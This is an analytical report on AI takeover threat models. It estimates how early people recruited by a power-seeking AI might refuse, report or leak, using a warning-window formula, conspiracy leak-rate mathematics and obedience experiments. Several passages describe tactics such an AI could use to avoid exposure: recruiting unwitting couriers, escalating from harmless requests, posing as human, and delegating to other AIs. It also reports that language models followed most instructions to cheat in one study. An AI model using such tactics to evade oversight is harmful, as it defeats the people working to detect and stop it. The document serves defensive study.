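# How Much Warning Recruited People Could Give of an AI Takeover: Refusals, Reports and Leaks

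## What warning a recruited person can give

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that people can no longer reverse, though this need not kill anyone. Researchers more often write of "loss of control", which they define in different ways. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found no agreed one. Some imply that the loss may be permanent, as it is in a takeover, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers leaves room for recovery.

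People can also lose control without any AI attempting to seize it. Gruetzemacher's examples include a society so dependent on AI that it can no longer agree to switch the systems off. That kind of loss involves no recruitment, but a deliberate attempt might depend on people doing things that the AI cannot do for itself. Some of those people might refuse, or tell someone, and defenders (anyone in a position to stop the plan, such as the AI's developer, the police, a government or a data centre operator) could then learn of it in time to act. How much time they would have depends on whom the AI approaches, what those people do next, and how quickly anyone acts on what they say.

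### Why software would need people

An AI program can reach whatever is connected to a network, but for anything else it needs a person or a machine that can do manual work. If a computer has no outside connection, somebody has to go to it and plug in a drive or a cable. Somebody also has to receive parcels at an address, then unpack and install the equipment inside. People still do most of the lab work needed to grow an organism or make a chemical, although machines may take over more and more of it.

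An AI may need people for legal reasons, since a lease, a bank account or a company registration generally requires a human to sign and answer for it. Servers rented in that person's name look like anybody else's, which is a good part of their value to the plan. The AI may also need inside information that often nobody has written down, such as who works the night shift or which alarm the staff have learned to ignore. It could persuade staff to share this, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats persuasion by an AI as a security risk to the organisations that develop such systems and use them internally. Employees there have the access that matters most, and they talk to the AI all day.

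In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, described his team's study of whether an AI could wipe out humanity using nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. The team concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective itself, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. If it lacked any of these, it would fail. Extinction is harder to achieve than takeover, so the result does not carry over directly. An AI that only had to make itself impossible to shut down might need fewer helpers. The third requirement is still relevant to warning, because everyone who helps the AI sees some of what it is doing,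 which makes its actions harder to hide.

Defenders can make that tension worse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, suggest rules under which several people must approve an action, and secrets that no holder can use alone. Gruetzemacher wants to require two people to be physically present when a power plant restarts after an emergency shutdown. Under such rules, an AI that could otherwise have managed with one recruit would need two, and either might talk.

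### What people do when an AI approaches them

A recruit is a person whom an AI approaches, directly or through others, to do something that serves its plan, whether or not the person agrees. A witting recruit knows that the task is part of something harmful, but doesn't necessarily know that an AI is behind it and might well think the employer is a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. An unwitting recruit does not know about the harm, like the hired caller in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) who reads out a script and may believe the job is harmless information gathering. An unwitting recruit can become witting partway through a job, for example by opening a box and seeing what is inside.

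If the person complies, defenders see at most the act itself, such as an extra entry in a door log, a delivery or a newly registered company. None of these stands out unless somebody already has a reason to look.

Other recruits hesitate and ask who is paying or why a label has to be removed. They put these questions to the AI or its go-between, so the side running the plan learns of their doubts first and can give them a better story or drop them and try someone else. Defenders find out only if the recruit also asks someone else, such as a colleague, a lawyer or an internet forum, or if the conversation takes place on a service whose operator monitors for such exchanges.

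Silent refusal means declining to help without telling anyone who could act on it. Someone who turns the job down and mentions it to a friend has still refused silently, unless the friend does something about it. A silent refusal delays the plan, which now needs another person or method, but defenders still don't know that anyone was approached. Each replacement recruited is another person who might speak up.

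A report is a deliberate account of the approach, given to an employer, a platform, an authority or a journalist. It is the most useful thing a recruit can produce, and it can include messages, payment details or a delivery address. A recruit who knows about the plot can describe it, but one who doesn't may have only an odd client to describe, and whoever receives the complaint has to recognize what it might mean. A recruit can also report without refusing, by agreeing to the work, going to the police, and continuing to answer messages under police direction.

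The last possibility is a leak, which is information about the plan that gets out through a participant by any route, deliberately or by accident. A participant who reports has leaked deliberately. Others boast, quarrel with a partner who then talks, or get arrested for something unrelated with the instructions still on their phone. These leaks can come from people who complied weeks earlier and had no intention of warning anyone. Defenders usually get only a fragment and have to work out what it belongs to.

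### The detection window

Whether any of this helps is a matter of time. The point of no return is the moment after which defenders can no longer stop the plan. It may pass quietly, well before anyone can see that control has changed hands. The handling delay is the time between a report being made and defenders acting on it, and it covers everything in between: reading the report, working out that it matters, checking it, finding somebody with the authority to act. The detection window is the time left after all that:

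W = T − (t + h)

T is the point of no return and t is the time of the first recognised report, both in days from the first approach. The handling delay, h, is also in days. A recognised report is one that defenders come to recognise for what it is. If a recruit writes to a platform on day 4 and a moderator files the message as spam, that message does not set t.

Designers of physical security use the same arithmetic. In slides on protecting high-security sites, Sandia (2024), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, says the guards' travel time after an alarm must be shorter than the delay still ahead of the intruder. An alarm counts as detection only once an operator has assessed it, and a fence counts as delay only if someone knows the intruder is there before he climbs it.

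By that last rule, a silent refusal gives defenders more time only in some cases, though a common intuition is that every refusal does. Suppose a refusal delays the plan by five days. If somebody else has already reported, T becomes five days later while t stays the same, and defenders gain all five days. If nobody has reported yet and the person who eventually will is the replacement, that person also hears from the AI five days later, so T and t move together and W does not change. A report from someone already in the plan, whose doubts develop on their own schedule, would be an exception.

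The comparison with guards and fences is limited because a site designer can time how long it takes to cut through a door, but nobody handling a strange report about an AI would know T. The formula still shows which delays matter and how much, but nobody could use it to calculate the time remaining.

### An invented timeline

In a made-up case, an AI writing under a false name offers a data centre technician money on day 0 to fit a small device inside a server cabinet. The technician puts off answering, worries about it, and tells the security manager on day 12. The manager checks the messages, calls in the AI's developer and gets permission to act, and staff cut off the affected machines on day 20. If nobody had intervened, the plan would have passed the point of no return on day 30. Here T = 30, t = 12 and h = 8, so the warning W is 30 − 12 − 8 = 10 days.

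Ten days sounds comfortable. Each of the rows below changes one number and leaves the other two alone.

| What changes | T | t | h | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| The technician reports on day 22 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| The technician reports on day 23 | 30 | 23 | 8 | −1 |
| Handling takes 19 days | 30 | 12 | 19 | −1 |
| The point of no return comes on day 19 | 19 | 12 | 8 | −1 |

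The warning shrinks by one day for each extra day the technician or the organisation takes, and for each day sooner the plan finishes. To use up the margin alone, the technician would have to take almost twice as long, the organisation would have to take more than twice as long, or the plan would have to finish in under two thirds of its original time.

Defenders have more control over h and t than over T. An employer can shorten h with a staffed hotline and an on-call person who has the authority to shut systems down, and can perhaps shorten t by making it easy and safe to speak. T depends mostly on the side attempting the takeover. If the point of no return came on day 10, before the technician had said anything, even the fastest hotline would not help, because t alone would exceed T. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could happen too fast for human decision-making.

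Defenders can also fail when W is positive, because they still have to finish the job within that window. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and removing the threat, which has to happen before anyone lifts the containment because the AI may have left dormant copies on other devices. If containment in the invented case took twelve days from the first action on day 20, a ten-day window would be too short. If the technician had refused without telling anyone, the formula would have no value for t until somebody else spoke.

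### Exposed early, or not in time

Researchers disagree about how such a case would go. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect an AI's need for human help to work against it. In their view, persuasion "is not assured", and an AI that relies on it takes on uncertainty and a likelihood of detection. Some of the people it approaches will refuse, and some of those will report it, so a plan that needs dozens of people to help knowingly can go wrong with any one of them. Anyone who holds this view has reason to support rules that force an AI to involve more people.

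Others doubt that an AI would plan so carelessly. It could start with harmless requests and drop anyone who asks questions. It could also manage with a handful of people, or with people who suspect nothing and so have nothing to report, such as a courier who thinks he is moving laboratory supplies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents can already hire strangers through online marketplaces to drive, carry things and meet others in person.

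Both expectations could be right about different plans, depending on how many witting people a plan needs before its point of no return and how long before that point the AI has to approach them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their view as a hypothesis that needs testing. Their view also concerns whether a plan is detected, but not when. A plot discovered on day 31 of the invented timeline would count as detected, even though the discovery came too late. The AI only has to keep its secret until T, so the argument that people eventually talk is less reassuring than it first appears. Showing that they would give real warning takes evidence about how soon they talk.

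No direct evidence shows what warning a recruited person could give, because nobody has observed an AI takeover attempt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, although some had used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also call loss of control hypothetical. They list warning signs in advance, as intelligence agencies do, and include "recruiting human assistance" as one way an AI might acquire resources without authorisation. A developer might catch that sign by monitoring the AI, but a recruit's report could reach defenders even if the AI had kept its activity out of the developer's logs.

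Most of the available evidence comes from people dealing with other people. Conspiracies that came to light give some idea of how often participants leak. Obedience experiments, in which an authority figure tells volunteers to do harm, show how many refuse and at what stage. Records of workplace reporting are relevant to both t and h, since they show how long employees wait to report and how long organisations then take to act. Online recruitment for sabotage in Ukraine is probably the closest match to the approach itself, since a stranger online offers money for a physical task. User reports on platforms show how quickly people flag a suspicious message. Marketplaces where AI agents hire people are the only source in which the requester is sometimes an AI. In nearly all the others, the organiser was a human who had limited time and could be arrested.

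## Leak rates estimated from exposed conspiracies

How early participants expose a plot depends on how many of them there are and how readily each one talks. The leak rate is the chance per person per unit of time that a participant exposes the plan. The best-known attempt to estimate it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examines whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. Its formula gives the chance that a secret has come out, based on how many people were in on it and how many years have passed.

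### From one person to a whole plot

Suppose each participant has the same chance p of giving the plot away in any one year. One person then stays quiet for the year with probability 1 − p. If N people know, and each acts independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one talks is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year. He then applies the Poisson distribution, the standard tool for counting rare and independent events, under which the chance of no event in t years is exp(−tφ). What remains is the chance L that the plot has leaked by then:

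L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here t is the plot's age in years. Grimes assumes that any participant's leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to end the plot, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders. He also holds p constant, so a participant is as likely to leak in the tenth year as in the first.

### Working backwards from three scandals

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that came out. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis in Alabama and kept withholding treatment after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. At the FBI's forensic laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound tests that had helped to convict innocent people.

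For each case Grimes had a duration and a rough headcount. To get from those to a leak rate, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, ln 2 / 6 is about 0.1155, so the chance that all 30,000 people stay silent for a year is 0.8845. The 30,000th root of 0.8845 is 0.99999591, so each person has about a 4 in a million chance of leaking in a year.

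| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | Leak rate per person per year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

The highest rate, for the FBI case, is sixty times the lowest, for PRISM. The two lasted equally long in this table, so the whole difference comes from dividing by 500 people instead of 30,000. FBI laboratory staff may have been sixty times as likely to talk as NSA staff, or Grimes may only have used a much narrower definition of who knew in the FBI case.

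He used the lowest rate in his own calculations. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving the 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.68 years. A plot that had to keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years could involve at most about 2,500 people.

### A plot that lasts weeks

Grimes was thinking about secrets that people keep for years, whereas an AI might need its recruits to stay silent only for weeks. For a short plot it is easier to work with the hazard, the rate at which a plot that is still secret comes out. If each of N people leaks at rate p, the hazard is close to N × p, and the chance of a leak within t years is

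L ≈ 1 − exp(−Npt)

With 1,000 participants at the low rate, Np is 0.00409 a year, which gives about a 0.4% chance of a leak in a year and 0.008% in a week. At the high rate, Np is 0.245 a year, and the chance is about 22% in a year but only about 0.5% in a week. The average wait for a first leak would be about 244 years at the low rate and four years at the high rate.

A plot with a thousand knowing participants would be very large. With ten, the weekly chance of exposure at the high rate is about 0.005%. Ross, a philosopher who examines arguments of this kind in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that by Grimes's method and at Grimes's low rate, a secret shared by 100 people has about a 4% chance of coming out in a century. Grimes himself thought that conspiracies that stay hidden probably do so more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet. If these rates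 applied to the people an AI recruited, defenders could expect almost no warning from them.

### Where the mathematics goes wrong

The published formula and the simpler hazard agree for small plots but diverge for larger ones. The table gives the chance of a leak in one week.

| People | Low rate, hazard Np | High rate, hazard Np | High rate, formula of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00008% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
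| 1,000 | 0.008% | 0.47% | 0.42% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 38% | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 99% | 1.9% |

The last column stops rising because Grimes uses φ, a probability that cannot exceed one, where the formula needs a rate. A million people at the high rate would produce about 245 leaks a year, but using φ as the rate reduces that to one. The formula therefore limits the chance of a leak in a week to 1 − exp(−1/52), or about 1.9%, however many people take part.

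Because of the same ceiling, the formula cannot give a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years, however large the plot. His estimates for the largest imagined plots are all just above that limit, including 3.68 years for a moon landing hoax and 3.17 years for a suppressed cancer cure involving 714,000 people. With the hazard Np, those times fall to about 1.8 years and one year. The mistake therefore overstates how long huge plots would stay secret. It has little effect on the results for a plot with a few dozen recruits or on the estimates of p, which would drop by about 6% for PRISM and the FBI.

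A different error affected plots whose membership shrinks. Grimes let N vary with time to allow for conspirators dying or dropping out, but he multiplied the elapsed time by the hazard at the end of the period, as though it had applied throughout. For 5,000 people with a leak rate of 5 in a million, half of whom disappear every ten years, his curve rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which a cumulative probability cannot do. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared it to a survival chart on which dead patients come back to life. The journalist Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, worked out that the curve showed, at each date, the chance of exposure if the plot had been that small from the start.

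The repair is to add up the hazard over the plot's whole life:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

Grimes published this version in *Correction* in March 2016. Under it, the chance of exposure in the example above is about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%, because people who have gone can no longer leak but earlier leaks stay public. This version also suits a plot that grows as it recruits.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the model to claims about the pandemic. It keeps the integral, with φ still inside it, but measures p per week instead of per year, which raises the ceiling from one leak a year to one a week. For a plot among 886,640 drug company employees, Grimes finds an even chance of exposure after 11 weeks. The annual version, with the same people and the same underlying leak rate, gives about 37 weeks. A sound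 model would give the same answer in either unit. The weekly version is much closer to the hazard Np, so it is better for short plots, but its leak rate is still the PRISM figure divided by the number of weeks in a year.

The independence assumption was also still in use in 2021. Ross doubts it because someone who has kept a secret for years will probably go on keeping it, and because senior conspirators can frighten junior ones into silence. Either would mean fewer leaks late in a long plot than a constant p implies. Dependence can also increase leaks, if one person's defection persuades others to get out while they can.

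### Who knew and who talked

Even with better arithmetic, it would be unclear what p describes, because the headcounts are for whole institutions. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff for PRISM and, for Tuskegee, the present officer strength of the whole Public Health Service, although a much smaller division ran the study. He acknowledged that these numbers were too high. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a detailed philosophical critique, Hagen (2022) objects that an institution's size is not even a rough guide to how many people know about something going on inside it. If 300 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a leak rate of about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the rate based on the NSA's entire staff.

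The people who exposed these secrets weren't part of the plots either. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, describes all three as outsiders who found something and objected to it. Whitehurst was checking and rechecking work, and Buxtun learned of the syphilis study through his job. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all of them worked in or for the institution concerned and were better placed than the public to notice. Even so, the cases are mainly evidence about bystanders. In an AI takeover attempt, the nearest equivalent would be a colleague who wonders why a technician is opening the wrong server cabinet. Grimes's data include no one in the technician's position, so they don't show what the technician would do.

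Hagen lists several earlier warnings in these cases that came to nothing. Before Snowden, the AT&T technician Mark Klein alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney raised related concerns. Buxtun tried repeatedly before he succeeded. A group that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial condemning the syphilis study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Hagen attributes Snowden's success to the proof he brought.

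So people talked sooner and more often than Grimes's figures imply, because he measured the time until the world accepted what they were saying. The FBI case shows this best. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and Grimes starts the six-year count in 1992 because the FBI knew of the problem from then on. In the terms of the detection window, those six years are nearly all handling delay. This case gives the highest of the three leak rates, which implies the most warning, yet the insider had been reporting from the start and his employer had ignored him.

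Hagen also discusses two objections by the philosopher David Coady to the general claim that conspiracies tend to fail. The first is that nobody can say what share of conspiracies are exposed, because nobody can list the ones that are still secret. The second is that exposure is not the same as failure. Many plots need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. Hagen's example is the propaganda campaign for the Iraq war, which some mainstream sources now accept as a genuine conspiracy, too late to have much effect. Hagen grants that exposure is the right kind of failure to consider when judging an old conspiracy theory, because the question is whether the secret would be out by now. Exposure is not the right measure for a takeover attempt, because Grimes's formula also counts leaks that come after the point of no return.

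One objection is that some participants would not know enough to leak anything important. Grimes answered it in 2021 by pointing out that scientists check each other's work, so a few insiders could not fool a whole field for long. That reply is reasonable for vaccines or climate data, but it is much weaker for a courier's errand, because nobody would repeat the errand to check it.

### Do the inputs favour the conspirators?

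Grimes's general defence is that he chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators wherever he could. He overestimated the number of people involved, took the longest realistic durations and then used the lowest leak rate he had found. If a plot still seems likely to fail under those assumptions, a real one should be even more likely to fail.

He is right about which way inflated headcounts bias his results, at least when estimating p. Dividing one exposure among too many people makes each of them look more discreet than they were. But when he applies the rate, he treats everyone at NASA as a party to the moon hoax, as Dentith points out, and this makes exposure look more likely. Somebody using his figures for a takeover plot could avoid this second error by counting only recruits who know about the plot. The first error would still make the rates too low, so on this count the true chance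 of a warning would be higher than the estimate.

Grimes's durations are less generous to conspirators than he suggests. He dates the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when he judges that withholding penicillin made the study unethical, although the study began in 1932. Hagen objects that it was unethical from the beginning and that the relevant duration is in any case how long people kept quiet, whatever the secret was. Counting from 1932 gives 40 years instead of 25 and a leak rate of 2.6 in a million, which is lower than the PRISM figure that Grimes calls his best case for conspirators. The FBI rate also depends on the start date. Grimes notes that counting from the laboratory's foundation in 1932 would cut it to about 2 in 100,000, but he rejects that date because the problems were unlikely to have been known so early.

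His assumption that each secret had reached at least even odds of exposure is unsupported, and he needs it to call his results lower bounds. PRISM may have been exposed unusually early by chance. If its chance of exposure by 2013 was 10%, the implied leak rate is about a seventh of his figure.

The hardest problem to fix, raised by Coady, is that the estimate uses only exposed conspiracies. If for every PRISM there were nine other programmes of the same size that ran just as long without being exposed, each programme would have had a 10% chance of exposure, and the leak rate would again be about a seventh of the estimate. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases might bias p upwards, but he thinks his other choices outweigh the bias. He also mentions how quickly Watergate unravelled, but Watergate is another exposed case, so it doesn't address the problem. Ross argues that a larger sample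 would not help either, because the secrets that survive may be the ones with harsher penalties for talking or more careful recruitment.

Overcounting the people who knew could make p a hundred times too low, and the missing secrets could make it too high by a factor that no one can estimate. Critics complained in the comments on the 2016 paper that three cases were far too few. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that there had previously been no estimates at all. That is fair, but defenders cannot use an estimate this uncertain to judge whether to expect a warning.

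### Two wartime secrets

Bletchley Park, where thousands of people worked on breaking German and other ciphers during the Second World War, is the usual example of a large secret that held. The British public heard little about it until Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, almost thirty years after the war ended. Round figures of 10,000 people and 30 years give a rough test of the two leak rates. At the low rate, such a secret has about a 29% chance of lasting, so its survival would not be very surprising. At the high rate, one would expect more than 70 leaks. This is evidence against applying the high FBI rate to every kind of secret, but the comparison has the same uncertainty about who knew what, since many of the staff saw only a small part of the work.

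John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, did leak deciphered German messages to the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, also leaked to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Most Americans first heard of the project that August, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Fuchs was not arrested until 1950.

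Grimes's formula doesn't account for a leak like that, because he assumes that any leak ends the plot. The Soviet government had good reason to keep quiet about what it was learning. A recruit in an AI's plan might likewise sell what he knows to a criminal group or a foreign government that would rather exploit the plan than stop it, and such a leak would give defenders no extra time.

### What it costs to talk

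A codebreaker in 1943 had strong reasons to keep quiet. Talking was a crime, it might have cost lives, and most of the staff believed in the work. Dentith's *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term for the opposite case. Pigden calls a conspiracy defectible when its members would lose little by giving it away and stand to gain a lot. His idea doesn't supply a number, but it gives a reason for p to differ between plots, which a single rate taken from PRISM cannot do.

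Defectibility can also change during a plot. Dentith gives the example of an official who helped a White House play down the COVID-19 pandemic. The official would probably be punished for confessing to the same president in a second term, but might be rewarded for confessing to his successor. Dentith adds that conspirators who see the danger may use threats to stop others from defecting.

Someone an AI has just approached has usually done nothing wrong yet and can report the offer at little risk. After taking the money and fitting the device, the same person faces prosecution and has a reason to say nothing. If so, the leak rate would be highest in the first days and fall once the recruit is compromised. A plotter would want the opposite pattern, and a constant p would describe it poorly. Defenders could limit the fall by offering immunity or a reward to people who come forward late.

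The early leak rate would have to be very high to matter in a small plot. Ten witting recruits would give an even chance of a leak within 30 days only if each had about a 7% chance of talking in that month, more than 3,000 times the rate Grimes derived from the FBI case. A rate that high is not absurd for people who have just heard a criminal proposal from a stranger. The staff of the NSA, the Public Health Service and the FBI had taken ordinary jobs, and most may never have had to decide whether to help a conspiracy.

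## How people respond when asked to help with wrongdoing

Psychologists have put volunteers in a position that most NSA and FBI staff may never have faced, in which somebody asks them directly to help with something wrong. Some volunteers refuse, but a silent refusal gives defenders no warning, and a person who went along with the request can report it as well as one who turned it down. If r is the chance that a person refuses, a the chance that someone who refuses also reports, and b the chance that someone who complies reports afterwards, then the chance that one approach produces a report is

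ra + (1 − r)b

If 80% of recruits refuse, 5% of those who refuse tell anyone, and nobody who complies does, each recruitment attempt has only a 4% chance of producing a report. Most obedience experiments measure how many people refuse, but not how many of those who refuse or comply go on to report the request.

### An experiment that counted reports

A 2012 study by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange is an exception. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) write in *On the dynamics of disobedience* that an experimenter asked Dutch students to write a message persuading others at their college to join a plainly risky study, and told them he meant to hide the risks. The supposed study was about sensory deprivation. The room contained a research committee's postbox, where students could leave a form if they thought the study unethical, according to Vaia's revision guide *Disobedience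 and Whistle Blowing*. A separate group of students heard about the situation and said what they would do.

| Response | Predicted by 138 students | Actual, 149 students |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 4% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The predicted rate of reporting was almost seven times the actual rate. An employer who asks staff whether they would report a suspicious approach should therefore expect far fewer to report one than say they would.

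114 students complied, 21 refused and 14 reported. Each of the 14 might have written the message before reporting or refused to write it, so these totals only set limits on a and b. If all 14 refused, then 14 of the 35 students who refused (40%) reported, and nobody who complied did. If all 14 wrote the message, then 14 of the 128 who complied (11%) reported, and nobody who refused did. Either way, at least 60% of those who refused told nobody on the committee.

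Even so, 9.4% in a single session is far above the rates that Grimes derived from exposed scandals, and above the 7% a month that would give an even chance of a leak from ten witting recruits. But reporting was about as easy as it could be. The forms were in the room, and the students didn't have to work out which office to approach or whether anyone would believe them. Someone who gets a strange offer by text message has to work out both alone. The count also leaves out delayed reports, because nobody had a chance to go home, worry for a week and then complain.

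### What makes people refuse

The 2017 study used a similar script with 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each version of the experiment. Each student received €4. The experimenter told them that earlier volunteers had experienced anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he had stopped some of them from leaving. He then asked the students for an enthusiastic message that left all this out.

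| What changed | Students who refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| The experimenter mentioned that other students had refused | 26% |
| The student had just turned down an improper request from a professor | 42% |
| The experimenter also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other people in the room objected and refused | 76% |
| Students only read about the request and predicted what they would do | 86% |

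Being with others who refused made the largest difference to what people did. Two people refusing in the same room more than tripled the refusal rate, while hearing about refusals elsewhere raised it by an amount that chance could explain. An AI that contacts people separately online keeps each of them in a situation close to the one in the first row of the table, because none of them sees anyone else object. Telling a hesitant recruit that others have said no would probably not help defenders much.

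Some of the 59% of students who refused in the version with meetings had no moral objection. One told the researchers that the sensory deprivation work was valuable and that the meetings were the only reason for refusing. A recruit who turns down a job because it pays too little or takes all weekend counts towards r but has no reason to report anything.

In one experiment, a professor asked students to testify falsely against a colleague who threatened his career. Students who refused found it easier to refuse the next request. If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI that opened with an outrageous request would make its next one easier to refuse, so it would do better to start with something harmless.

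Students who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes submission to established authorities, were somewhat less likely to refuse. The 2012 experiment, however, had found no personality differences between students who obeyed, refused or reported. An AI that could choose among thousands of people after long conversations with them might find recruits more compliant than the average student. If so, laboratory averages would overstate how often its recruits would refuse or report.

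### The point at which people balk

The Palermo students faced one request and had a few minutes to consider it. In his 1960s experiments, Stanley Milgram asked for harm in small steps, telling volunteers to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer and to raise the voltage every time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. About 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although psychiatrists had expected only about 1% to do so. In the best-known version, nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall. The session ended once a volunteer firmly refused. Milgram's counts show the voltage at which each person stopped, but not whether anyone complained to the university afterwards.

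Many volunteers showed discomfort long before they stopped, if they stopped at all. Matthew Hollander studied recordings of more than 100 of Milgram's sessions and found six ways in which people resisted (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015). The milder ones included silence, hesitation, groaning and sighing, and some people who used them still obeyed to the end. A recruit's hesitation is therefore weak evidence that they will refuse. In Milgram's laboratory, only the experimenter saw the volunteers hesitate, and he told them to continue.

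In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) had participants make increasingly hostile comments, rather than give shocks, to someone who kept failing a task. Only 30% followed every order, and the rest refused at some point as the comments got worse. So asking in small steps does not guarantee obedience, but it tends to delay refusal. This helps defenders in one way, because someone who backs out at the eighth step can describe the first seven. But that person may be reluctant to tell the police because they carried out those steps themselves.

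Milgram found that other people's behavior had at least as strong an effect as it did in Palermo. When volunteers watched others rebel, 90% rebelled too, and when they watched someone obey to the end, 92% did the same. This complicates the case for rules that require two people to approve or carry out a dangerous action. The second person protects the system if he objects, but if the AI has already won him over, the first person follows his example.

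### When an AI does the asking

In all these experiments, a human authority was in the room. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, tested whether people obey a machine in the same way. Across four experiments with 1,701 people, participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including when real incentives were involved. How much of a mind participants thought the supervisor had partly explained the difference. The researchers tested this explanation by varying how much of a mind the supervisor appeared to have, using two AI supervisors in one experiment and two human supervisors in another. Participants' age and general tendency to comply without arguing also affected the results.

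Advice seems to work differently from orders. The University of Cologne's *When AI Becomes an Accomplice* summarises experiments in which a team led by the economist Bernd Irlenbusch compared advice written by an AI with advice written by people. Advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether an AI or a person had written it, even when they were told it came from an AI. Advice to be honest had no effect. A possible reason is that an order depends on the standing of whoever gives it, whereas advice to cheat only has to supply an excuse for something the listener already finds tempting.

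Knowing that the requester is an AI probably lowers compliance when the AI acts as a boss, but may make little difference when it acts as a helpful adviser. An AI seeking power could choose the adviser role, or it could pretend to be human so that the recruit would have no reason to discount its orders. A law requiring AI systems to identify themselves would help only with systems that obeyed it. The experiments measured compliance, not reporting, and it is hard to guess how an AI requester would affect a and b. Someone who discovers that a machine has been giving the orders might go straight to a journalist, or might dismiss the exchange as a malfunction.

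In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people and language models carry out requests to cheat. They had 390 people write instructions for reporting a series of die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Some asked for honest reports and others for cheating on every roll. The researchers gave these instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned more if they followed them. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 869 people and a task where cheating meant hiding income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

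People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and about 95% in the die-roll task. All four are now well behind the best models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Adding a plain prohibition to the end of the instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty reduced it less.

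The figure for humans is more hopeful for defenders than the 77% obedience in the Dutch laboratory. Participants in this study worked online from a stranger's written instructions, with no experimenter present, which is closer to how an AI would usually reach someone. The two studies' tasks differed too much to conclude that distance alone made people more willing to refuse. Participants in this study also had no one to report to, and all the requesters were human.

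The comparison with language models, however, suggests less warning, because an AI might give a job to another AI instead of a person wherever software can do it. That would remove a possible witness, although Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Defenders would then depend more on logs and less on people's willingness to refuse or report.

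### Small requests and grave ones

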